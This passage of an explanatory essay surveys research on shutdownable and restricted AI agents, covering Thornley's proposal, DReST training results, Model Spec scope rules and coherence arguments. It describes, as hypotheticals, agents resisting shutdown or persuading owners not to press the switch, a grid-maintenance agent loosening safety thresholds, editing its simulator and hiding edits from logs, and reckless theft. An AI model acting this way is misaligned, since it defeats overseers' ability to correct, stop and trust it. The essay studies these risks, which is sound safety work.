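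MONA removes one incentive for long-term scheming, but it does not guarantee a myopic agent, because a model that acquired long-term aims in some other way could keep them.

MONA partly answers the objection that long projects need long horizons. The agent can work on a project for years if the overseer can tell which steps are promising, but it won't learn strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to top players until the game was over. They expect the method to reduce performance somewhat. For the systems of early 2025 they recommend more monitoring instead of MONA, which they intend for systems whose plans people can no longer check. Approval is also hardest to give for those systems, and much therefore depends on whether people can divide the work into steps small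 enough to judge.

### The shutdown problem

A horizon limits what an agent gains from power after the end, but not what it gains from staying on until then. If the operator reached for BoMAI's off switch halfway through an episode, BoMAI would stand to lose the other half's reward. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as that of designing an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button;
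2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An agent that does nothing easily meets the first two requirements. In an earlier essay, *The shutdown problem*, Thornley observes that useful agents need tools such as web browsers and robot limbs, which may also let them resist shutdown. He therefore looks for preferences that would give them no motive to resist.

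Most preferences give an agent a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can protect the button, press it or leave it alone. Suppose the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways and it cares only about results, not about tampering as such. It will protect the button if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. It will reliably leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

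Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reach a similar conclusion about situations that an agent never met in training. If a set of rewards would lead a sufficiently patient agent to shut down in such a situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to would make it stay on. With nine such states, every set of rewards that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't. If training is equally likely to produce any of these sets, the agent will choose shutdown at most one time in ten.

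Thorstad thinks that neither theorem shows that dangerous resistance is likely. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm and because the AI cares what people want. Thorstad also rejects the assumption that all rewards consistent with training are equally likely, because training teaches general lessons. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. His criticism of the assumption about rewards seems right, but his argument about shutdown requests depends on an AI that already cares about people's wishes, and Thornley wants a safeguard in case training fails to produce such an AI.

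Researchers have proposed other safeguards, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists several. One is to give an agent a utility function that runs out after a set period, so that it prefers to shut down then. Another is to make shutdown the agent's goal and have the agent reach it by doing useful work. Stuart Armstrong proposed correcting the utility function so that the agent's expected utility is the same whether it shuts down or stays on. Thornley objects that Armstrong's agents behave as if they were certain that nobody will shut them down, so they have no reason to keep the off switch working.

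### Comparing only histories of the same length

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is an agent that may prefer one history to another of the same length but has no preference between histories of different lengths. A history is everything that happens up to shutdown. Preferences here describe behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it reliably chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

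Suppose, using Thornley's numbers, that a paperclip-making robot will run for either one day or two. It can leave its off switch alone or block it. If it blocks the switch, it makes one fewer paperclip on the first day but is much more likely to run for a second.

| Option | Total if it runs for one day | Total if it runs for two days | Chance of a second day | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
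| Leave the switch alone | 1 | 3 | 10% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Block the switch | 0 | 2 | 90% | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

A robot that maximised its expected number of paperclips would block the switch. Thornley's robot instead compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Leaving the switch alone gives 1 paperclip rather than 0 if the robot runs for one day, and 3 rather than 2 if it runs for two days, so it leaves the switch alone.

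Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference about the length of its history won't resist shutdown at random in the real world, because it is never certain that an option will lead to a short history or a long one. Its actions only shift the chances, and it has no reason to give anything up for that shift when it prefers neither outcome. It would resist at random if one option guaranteed a short history and the other a long one. Thornley compares the agent to a customer whose free ice cream flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't slip the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

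He proves that such an agent never resists shutdown when resisting would leave it worse off at some length and no better off at any other. He thinks this covers almost every case, because resistance takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. An agent might still block the shutdown switch by accident, say by building a factory on top of it, so he recommends several switches.

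The reasoning resembles a well-known fallacy. Thorstad describes a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. He ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar example by pointing out that the argument fails only because the man would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail. The robot has no such preference between a long history and a short one. So the robot isn't irrational, at least if it can be rational to have gaps in one's preferences, but its owner may care a great deal about how long it runs.

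### What the agent will still do

An agent with no preference about how long it runs before shutdown can still plan ahead. Suppose it can earn its user $1 today and nothing tomorrow, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow. Under a further condition that Thornley derives, it adds up the value of each option over the possible lengths, ignoring how its choice affects their probabilities. Taking the dollar earns $1 if shutdown comes after today and $1 if it comes after tomorrow, for a total of 2. Waiting earns $0 and $3 in those cases, for a total of 3, so the agent waits. Thornley compares it to people who are certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. They would still save money and plan careers.

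They might also be reckless. In another of his examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn a further $100 if it is still running the next day. Theft makes early shutdown 99% likely, and work makes it only 1% likely. The expected earnings are therefore

- work: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 101 = $100;
- theft: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = $3.

Thornley's agent steals because it prefers $2 to $1 and $102 to $101. He replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing, and can do the same for every other bad habit. This is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, but it works only if people survive each mistake and can tolerate the damage. An agent that doesn't mind provoking its own shutdown could do a great deal of damage before someone shuts it down.

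The agent can also gain by choosing when to survive. It ignores how likely a long history is, but not how good long histories are on average. In one of Thornley's cases, it can build a robot that will prevent the agent's shutdown only if a coin toss goes well. This raises the agent's average earnings in long histories from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leaves its average in short histories at $2, so it builds the robot. If the robot costs $1, the averages become about $2.33 and $1, and the agent doesn't build it. Thornley expects such schemes to use substantial resources in practice, and any that don't to be easy to notice, because the agent won't spend extra resources to hide them.

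### Training by varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train these preferences. They call it DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent goes through the same situation many times without remembering its earlier choices, and earns less for choosing a length that it has already chosen often. On run i, a coin of value c earns

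λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at this length.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the short one on its first two runs. On the third run, choosing the short one again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the long one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't remember its choices, so it can't alternate between the lengths. Its best strategy is to choose each with equal probability and then collect as much as possible. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one.

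Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues then used neural networks and tested them on 200 grids that they had not seen in training. In one example, the agent has two moves and can reach a coin worth 2, or it can press a button that gives it a third move and reach a coin worth 4. The researchers measured two things:

- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.
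- Neutrality is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 for even odds, about 0.47 for odds of nine to one, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length.

PPO and A2C, in the table below, are two standard learning algorithms. The language models answered multiple-choice questions instead of moving around a grid.

| System | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
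| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary reward | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The gridworld agents trained with DReST were less useful than the others on the training grids but more useful on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids.

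An updated account, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, covers two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After DReST training, both scored almost 1 on both measures. The more important test used 500 questions of a kind not used in training. In each, as in the paperclip example, the model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every length, a trade that raised its expected score. Training cut Qwen's average probability of accepting the trade from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, accepting was each model's most likely answer to more than half of the questions, and after training it almost never was.

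This is encouraging, because nobody had trained the models on that kind of choice. But Thornley's theory predicts that they should never sacrifice anything to influence shutdown, and a model that picked its answers according to these probabilities would still do so about a quarter of the time. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it may have learned to avoid anything to do with shutdown instead of learning the intended preference. The tests all used short questions that stated the odds. The researchers plan to test agents that do real work on computers.

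### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score does not reflect what DReST gives up. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins in a short run, or press a button and collect 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 51. Both score 1.0 for usefulness, because each collects every coin available in the run length it chose. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Thorstad calls this a high safety tax, meaning usefulness lost for the sake of safety, and doubts that it is justified when the argument that AI would dangerously resist shutdown is incomplete.

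Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they haven't yet tested. Thornley's theory suggests, however, that the loss would be smaller outside a gridworld. An agent that can only shift the chances of shutdown doesn't choose at random, and it still makes long-term investments. It can also protect itself from accidents, because only a particular signal counts as shutdown. A rubbish-collecting robot would wait for a gap in the traffic, because a crushed robot would collect nothing in the time left before the signal, which the accident wouldn't shorten.

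In Thorstad's example, the agent also controls the button that extends its run. If its owner controlled the button, she could press it whenever a longer run was worthwhile, and the agent would collect all 100 coins. Recklessness is harder to avoid, because an owner can't compensate when the agent gives up $100 of future work for an extra dollar today. She would have to train it to value whatever its recklessness puts at risk, and she may not know what that is until something has gone wrong.

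## Restrictions on how a goal may be pursued

Thornley's reckless agent stole because stealing paid a dollar more than working. Its owner could forbid theft instead of training it to value everything that theft puts at risk. The agent would still be free to earn as much as it could by honest means. But a designer can build "don't steal" into an agent in several ways, which lead to very different behaviour when the agent has a lot to gain from stealing.

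### A price, a cap and strict priority

Suppose a hospital asks an AI to raise as much money as it can, but doesn't want it to lie to donors. The aim is open-ended. Let U be the amount a plan is expected to raise, in thousands of pounds, and C the expected number of lies. The hospital could use any of three rules:

- **Price:** maximise U − λC, where λ is the charge for each lie.
- **Cap:** maximise U subject to C ≤ d, where d is the largest expected number of lies allowed.
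- **Strict priority:** find the plans with the lowest C, and use U only to choose among them.

The table compares three plans when λ is 60, first with ordinary donors and then with donors ten times as rich.

| Plan | Lies | Raised | Raised minus price | Raised from richer donors | Raised from richer donors minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest appeal | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One invented story | 1 | 150 | 90 | 1,500 | 1,440 |
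| Ten invented stories | 10 | 400 | −200 | 4,000 | 3,400 |

If a fundraising AI receives a fixed penalty for each lie, it is honest with ordinary donors but tells ten lies to rich ones, because the extra money outweighs the penalty. Any fixed penalty has this weakness, including an impact penalty. If the AI is limited to one lie, it tells one lie in both cases. If honesty takes strict priority over raising money, it stays honest however rich the donors are.

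A cap on lies works like a penalty per lie that rises with the stakes. For a single lie to be the best plan, the hospital would have to set the penalty between about 28 and 50 per lie with ordinary donors, and between about 278 and 500 with richer ones. With a cap, it doesn't have to guess the right penalty. But the AI will tell as many lies as the cap allows whenever lying helps at all. A cap on the expected number of lies also permits rare disasters. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of a million lies has an expected number of one, so a cap of one allows it.

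### An order that no task can outweigh

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies strict priority to the shutdown problem. In its model, a robot has to learn the preferences of the person it helps, and she can tell it to shut down. The paper shows that the robot can't be both useful and reliably shut down if its utility is the sum of a part for the task and an independent part for shutting down. For instance, a fixed bonus for switching off would also reward the robot for doing so when nobody had asked it to. The value of switching off therefore has to depend on what the person says.

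A finite bonus for obeying isn't enough either. If obeying is worth 1,000, the robot will ignore the order whenever doing so lets it finish a task worth 1,001. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give up the Archimedean property, which rules out infinitely large differences in value. Their robot in effect gives each act two scores, one for obedience and one for the task, and compares task scores only when obedience scores are tied. Obeying a shutdown order might score (1, 0), while evading it to finish an enormous task scores (0, 1,000,000,000), so the robot obeys. If the person tells it to carry on, every way of carrying on has the same obedience score, so the robot picks the one that does the task best.

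They suggest the same ordering for a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions that usually take precedence over what a user types. Without a rule like this, a robot's willingness to defer to a person may depend on how unsure it is about what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants.

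Their ranking determines how the robot should respond to an order, but not what it may do beforehand. Suppose the robot expects an order to shut down and could talk its owner out of giving it. Persuading her would disobey no order and let the robot get more of the task done, so it is the better plan if only the two scores count. To rule this out, the robot would need a further rule against influencing whether the order is given, or something like Thornley's proposal that it have no preference about how long it runs.

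### Judging outcomes and judging actions

The hospital also has to decide whether C counts results, such as donors who end up with false beliefs, or acts, such as writing a sentence the AI knows to be false. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an objective "consequentialist" if it scores only outcomes and "deontological" if it scores the agent's actions directly. Training an AI to imitate people is deontological in this sense, and MONA's approval of each step is similar. Marklund and colleagues think the great promise of superintelligence depends on consequentialist objectives, because these let a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

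They argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe. One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and triggers a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer can forbid either trick once she has thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

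Incompetence is much safer. A robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two levels. Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that an objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

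information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The further the threshold is above what an arbitrary objective would achieve, the larger D is. The designer has to identify a safe outcome, but the agent may be unable to reach it, so the agent needs a list of about 1/p alternatives.

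Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, far less than AI companies already use in training. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers in practice. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. The list might need millions or billions of such entries. Their conclusion that safe objectives are out of reach depends on these rough estimates as well as on the theorem.

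The theorem also has strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the best plan for the objective.
- Which outcomes people like is independent of which ones the agent can reach.
- Knowing how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about any other.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues prove another version of the theorem in which outcomes fall into known clusters of equally good outcomes. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes may be either all reachable or all out of reach. Their argument seems too pessimistic for broad clusters. A capable fundraiser could almost always reach *some* future in which the hospital has its money and nobody has deceived a donor. For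 a cluster that broad, p would be close to 1 and the theorem would require very little information.

The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score actions, so it gives no reason to think them dangerous or safe. But it may cover more restrictions than it seems to. If the grid company penalizes its agent for each edit to the simulator that appears in the logs, the penalty is still part of an objective about outcomes, because the logs are part of the outcome, and the agent could avoid it by keeping its edits out of the logs. To score the action itself, someone or something has to check the edit as the agent makes it.

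Marklund and colleagues also find that weaker optimisation can be useful. Under a mild condition, however little information a designer can supply, some objective improves on uninformed behaviour if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that behaviour. This fits Taylor's reasons for proposing the quantilizer. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting people correct the objective while the agent works, which removes the first assumption.

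### Limits that developers publish

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a *Model Spec* that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added principles on scope and side effects in September 2025, as its models began to act in the world as well as chat. The October 2025 version spells out these principles, combining bounds on the goal with restrictions on the means (OpenAI, 2025).

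| Clause in the October 2025 version | What the model must do | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| No other objectives | Pursue only goals that follow from its instructions | On where goals come from |
| Shutdown timer | Stop at a set time until someone confirms a new scope | Bound on time |
| Maximum cost | Stay within an agreed budget | Bound on effort |
| Allowed tools and high-risk activities | Use only agreed tools; don't hack, deceive, acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify itself without explicit authorisation | Restriction on means |
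| Side effects | Keep actions in proportion to the task and prefer reversible ones | Closer to a price than a ban |

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to book a business trip to London. The model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for booking, and asks for approval before it starts. It may not exceed the agreed scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest, and any sub-agents it uses must stay within that scope too.

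The clause against other objectives bans self-preservation and gathering resources as ends in themselves, but it lets a model consider them when they are strictly instrumental to following instructions. Omohundro's chess robot had that kind of reason to stay switched on. The scope clause does more to block instrumental goals, because it bans acquiring resources without explicit authorisation. The clause against other objectives also doesn't make a goal small. A user could still ask for as much money as possible, and the timer and the budget would then have to limit the task.

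OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and those at the top level, called "root", override anything a developer or user asks for, which resembles strict priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats side effects less strictly, saying that models should weigh them against finishing the task quickly and well.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company did so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm, one of the Spec's five values, now means both respecting firm boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences.

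The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. He regretted that OpenAI had moved the principle on side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He welcomed a new section that tells models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that the Spec describes a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet it.

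Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a constitution for Claude in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). The constitution describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and the kind of entity it would like Claude to be, and explains why. Anthropic uses it in training, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

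A limit that comes from character works like Thorstad's reasons for not robbing a bank. An honest fundraiser doesn't need a list of forbidden lies, and she will probably behave well in situations nobody foresaw. But an outsider would find it harder to check whether she has been honest than whether she has kept to a budget. And if she weighs honesty against other things, a large enough donation might outweigh it, as it did the price in the table.

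### Gaps in the rules

Suppose the hospital forbids its AI to write any sentence it knows to be false. The AI could still mislead donors with true sentences, print a photograph of a much shabbier ward in another town, or hire an agency known for lying. Strict priority doesn't prevent these tricks, because none of them counts as a lie under C. The AI is likely to find more such tricks the more capable it is and the more it has to gain.

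Developers can list what an AI may do instead of what it may not do, as OpenAI does with allowed tools. Unforeseen methods are then off limits unless someone has approved them. This closes many gaps, but an AI that may only send letters can still send misleading ones.

Another is to tell the AI to follow the spirit of a rule as well as its letter. OpenAI does this, and Mowshowitz notes that the new version also tells models not to get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, which would rule out hiring the agency. A language model probably understands what the hospital meant, but an AI that has learned to value donations above all else would have a reason to interpret the rule conveniently or ignore its spirit. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Telling an AI to follow the spirit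 of a rule therefore works only if it isn't looking for a way round the rule, and the instruction doesn't ensure that.

### When every plan carries some risk

Strict priority can also cause the opposite problem and stop an agent from doing anything. Suppose each letter has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a misprint that makes it false. A mailing of 10,000 honest letters then has an expected 0.01 false statements, and sending nothing has none. If C counts misprints, the AI will send nothing, however much money the hospital loses. If the hospital insists on a mailing, the restriction could become an open-ended objective, with the AI proofreading for ever, however harmful the delay.

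The hospital could tell the AI to ignore any risk below one in 10,000. But small risks add up over many decisions, as they do for a quantilizer. Applying the limit to the whole plan prevents this, but it turns strict priority back into a cap, so the AI may again take as much risk as the cap allows.

A better reply, at least for lying, is to restrict only what the AI does knowingly. A misprint isn't a lie, and the AI can be sure of not writing what it believes to be false. This is an advantage of judging actions rather than outcomes. But this rule doesn't cover carelessness, so the hospital would also need a softer rule about taking care, much as OpenAI has guidance on side effects alongside its firm prohibitions.

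Rules can also conflict, so that whatever the AI does will break one of them. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to do nothing when two root-level principles conflicted. That is sensible for an AI drafting letters but might not be for one halfway through moving patients' records to a new system. OpenAI partly dealt with this by telling models to prepare for interruptions before taking an irreversible step, for example by making a backup.

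### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

A rule against lying is different from a goal of minimizing lies. Suppose the hospital's AI learns that a rival fundraiser is about to send out ten lies, and it could stop him by telling one lie to his printer. If C counts everybody's lies, the AI will tell that lie, because one is fewer than ten. Under strict priority, it would also have to police every fundraiser it could reach before raising any money for the hospital. C was meant to restrict the AI, but it would give the AI a reason to seek control over other people.

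If C counts only the AI's own lies, the AI will leave the rival alone, but it might still lie today to get out of an assignment in which it expected to tell five lies. To prevent this, the rule has to apply to each act separately rather than to a lifetime total.

OpenAI has chosen rules of this narrower kind. Its models may not act as enforcers of law or morality, which rules out whistleblowing on their own initiative. They also may not set out to benefit humanity unless told to, because the company regards that as its own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

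An AI with restrictions on how it pursues its goal may stand by when it could easily have prevented something terrible. OpenAI leaves such cases to people. It monitors how customers use its models and, after human review, may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. This works only if the monitoring detects the threat and a reviewer acts in time. A model allowed to intervene might act sooner, but it would have to judge for itself when harm was likely enough to justify breaking its other rules.

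## Does consistent choice require a single utility function?

Some of the designs described so far have no ordinary utility function. A robot that puts obedience strictly before its task won't give up any obedience for any amount of work, and Thornley's robot has no preference about how long it runs. What researchers call a coherence argument, which goes back to Omohundro in 2007, suggests that neither design would last in a highly capable AI. According to this argument, an agent whose choices don't fit a utility function is open to a sure loss, and a capable agent would avoid such losses.

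### Four axioms

The argument borrows a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. In the version that Thornley (2023) gives in *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

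- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, then it prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, as long as it would get the same thing otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

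The walker with the umbrella shows how utilities can be assigned. She most prefers being dry with free hands, then being dry with an umbrella to carry, then being wet. We can assign the best outcome a utility of 10 and the worst a utility of 0. We then ask her what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be exactly as good to her as carrying the umbrella. If she answers 50%, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5. Completeness ensures that she can answer every such question, continuity ensures that some probability makes the two options equally good, and the other two axioms ensure that her answers are consistent with each other.

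The theorem doesn't mention losses. To reach a conclusion about capable AI, someone has to show that breaking the axioms is costly.

### How a money pump works

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts but that leaves the agent worse off. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of a man who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza, but pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts free swaps, first to onion and then back to mushroom, so he ends up with his original option and one penny less. His strategy is "dominated", because keeping the original option would have been better in one respect and worse in none.

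Inconsistent rates of exchange cause similar losses. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with, because she gave four apples for each orange but got only two or three when she traded oranges back. Yudkowsky argues that if no set of relative values fits a person's trades, other trades would have left that person with more of some fruit and no less of any other.

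The pump against incomplete preferences is subtler. Suppose a woman has to choose among these options, adapted from Thornley's examples:

- A is a Fabergé egg and a dollar.
- A-minus is the egg without the dollar.
- B is her long-lost wedding album.

Suppose someone prefers A to A-minus, which is A less a dollar, but can't rank B, an album, against either. If she has A and a dealer offers her B for it, she may accept, since she doesn't prefer A to B. If he then offers her A-minus for B, she may accept that too, since she doesn't prefer B to A-minus. She would then be a dollar worse off than when she started, and this can happen even if she knew about both offers in advance.

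Thornley says that the woman has a "preferential gap" between the egg and the album, which is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose the first pot once it contains an eleventh dollar, but an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. Thornley adds that having to choose doesn't remove the gap, because the woman could choose arbitrarily.

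### What Yudkowsky concludes

Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that doesn't waste the things it wants must act as though it gave everything consistent relative values and weighted those values by probability. He means this only as a description of its behaviour.

He also accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But if a very capable AI had a circular preference that was too hard for it to find, people probably couldn't find it either. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues more precisely that strong and general optimisation should remove any inconsistency simple enough for people to predict, so such an AI will look consistent to us.

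*Optimized agent appears coherent* describes how this might happen. An AI with a jumble of shifting drives might notice that it was wasting money and modify itself. Its programmers might also object to paying for taxi rides in a circle. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers San Jose to Berkeley, Berkeley to San Francisco, and San Francisco to San Jose ends up paying for such rides.

### Refusing the second trade

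Thornley replies that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Some of the theorems that people cite, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, are not about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

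The case for a single utility function therefore depends on money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions about how an agent will respond to a series of offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to support expected utility theory this way. As Thornley points out, its arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so if the money pump against incomplete preferences fails, those arguments are undermined too.

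Thornley thinks it fails. An agent can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the woman who has given up A for the album will refuse A-minus, because it is worse than A. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, since she never preferred A-minus to the album.

He also argues that the rule will never force her to act against a preference. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the rule forbids B because it is worse than A. She has to take C, which goes against her preferences only if she prefers B to C. But in that case C is also worse than A, so both remaining options are worse than the one she gave up. If she had known that in advance, she would have kept A. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming, and that she can predict her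 own later choices. If an unexpected offer does force her to act against a preference, the cause is her lack of information, not her preferences.

The rule isn't enough on its own, because it is based only on past choices. Suppose the woman starts with A-minus, and can trade it for the album and then trade the album for A. If she declines the album, she doesn't break the rule, but she keeps A-minus when she could have had A. To avoid this, she has to compare whole plans and reject any plan whose result is worse than another's. That requires more foresight, but still not a complete ranking.

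A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that this woman will eventually look as if her preferences were complete. After giving up A for the album, she refuses A-minus, just as she would if she preferred the album. The more options she has turned down, the more her past choices determine what she does next. An observer of a single run of her choices could probably write down a complete ranking that fits them.

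That is true of a single series of offers, but the ranking would depend on their order. If she had started with the album, she might have swapped it for A-minus without breaking her rule. No fixed ranking of the three items describes someone who would do both. Thornley's proposal for shutdown also needs only one gap to last: the robot must remain unwilling to give anything up for a longer or shorter run. The pump doesn't force the robot to close that gap.

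### What consistency is worth

Strict priority violates a different axiom, continuity. If obedience always comes first, no gain in the task can make up for even a tiny risk of disobedience. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds that nobody has a money pump against this. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, and the same amount to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it has no sure loss, though its behavior may be odd. The coherence argument therefore gives a robot no reason to abandon strict priority.

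Bales is less sure than Thornley about incomplete preferences. He suspects that the argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict an AI's behaviour, but he doesn't develop the point. He mainly doubts whether a capable AI would bother to avoid every possible money pump.

Bales notes that company boards compete in a harsh environment but often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member may be consistent, but the board prefers, by majority, X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because these cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because people's preferences respond to more detail and so have more ways to conflict.

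Avoiding money pumps also protects an agent less than it seems to, because swindlers usually rely on lies, threats or superior knowledge of the stock market, not on inconsistencies in their victims' preferences. A developer with limited resources might protect an AI better by teaching it finance than by making its preferences more consistent. No realistic computer could make its preferences exactly consistent over a detailed picture of the world anyway.

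An inconsistent AI also might not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it can build a successor that reverses the last preference. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, which the first AI would consider a worse outcome because it prefers C to A.

The comparison with boards is the weakest part of this argument, because a board is several agents and its chair can end a cycle of votes. The point about waste is stronger, because training and engineers will remove only the waste that shows up, as with conflicting motives. Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that AI systems will be pushed towards consistency, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a similar idea.

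Money pumps can't support much more than that. If a gap in an AI's preferences doesn't make it lose anything, there is no waste for training to remove.

### A utility function for twitching

Shah's objection would stand even if every capable AI had to maximise some utility function. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains it, any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, such as one that rates what the agent did above everything else it could have done.

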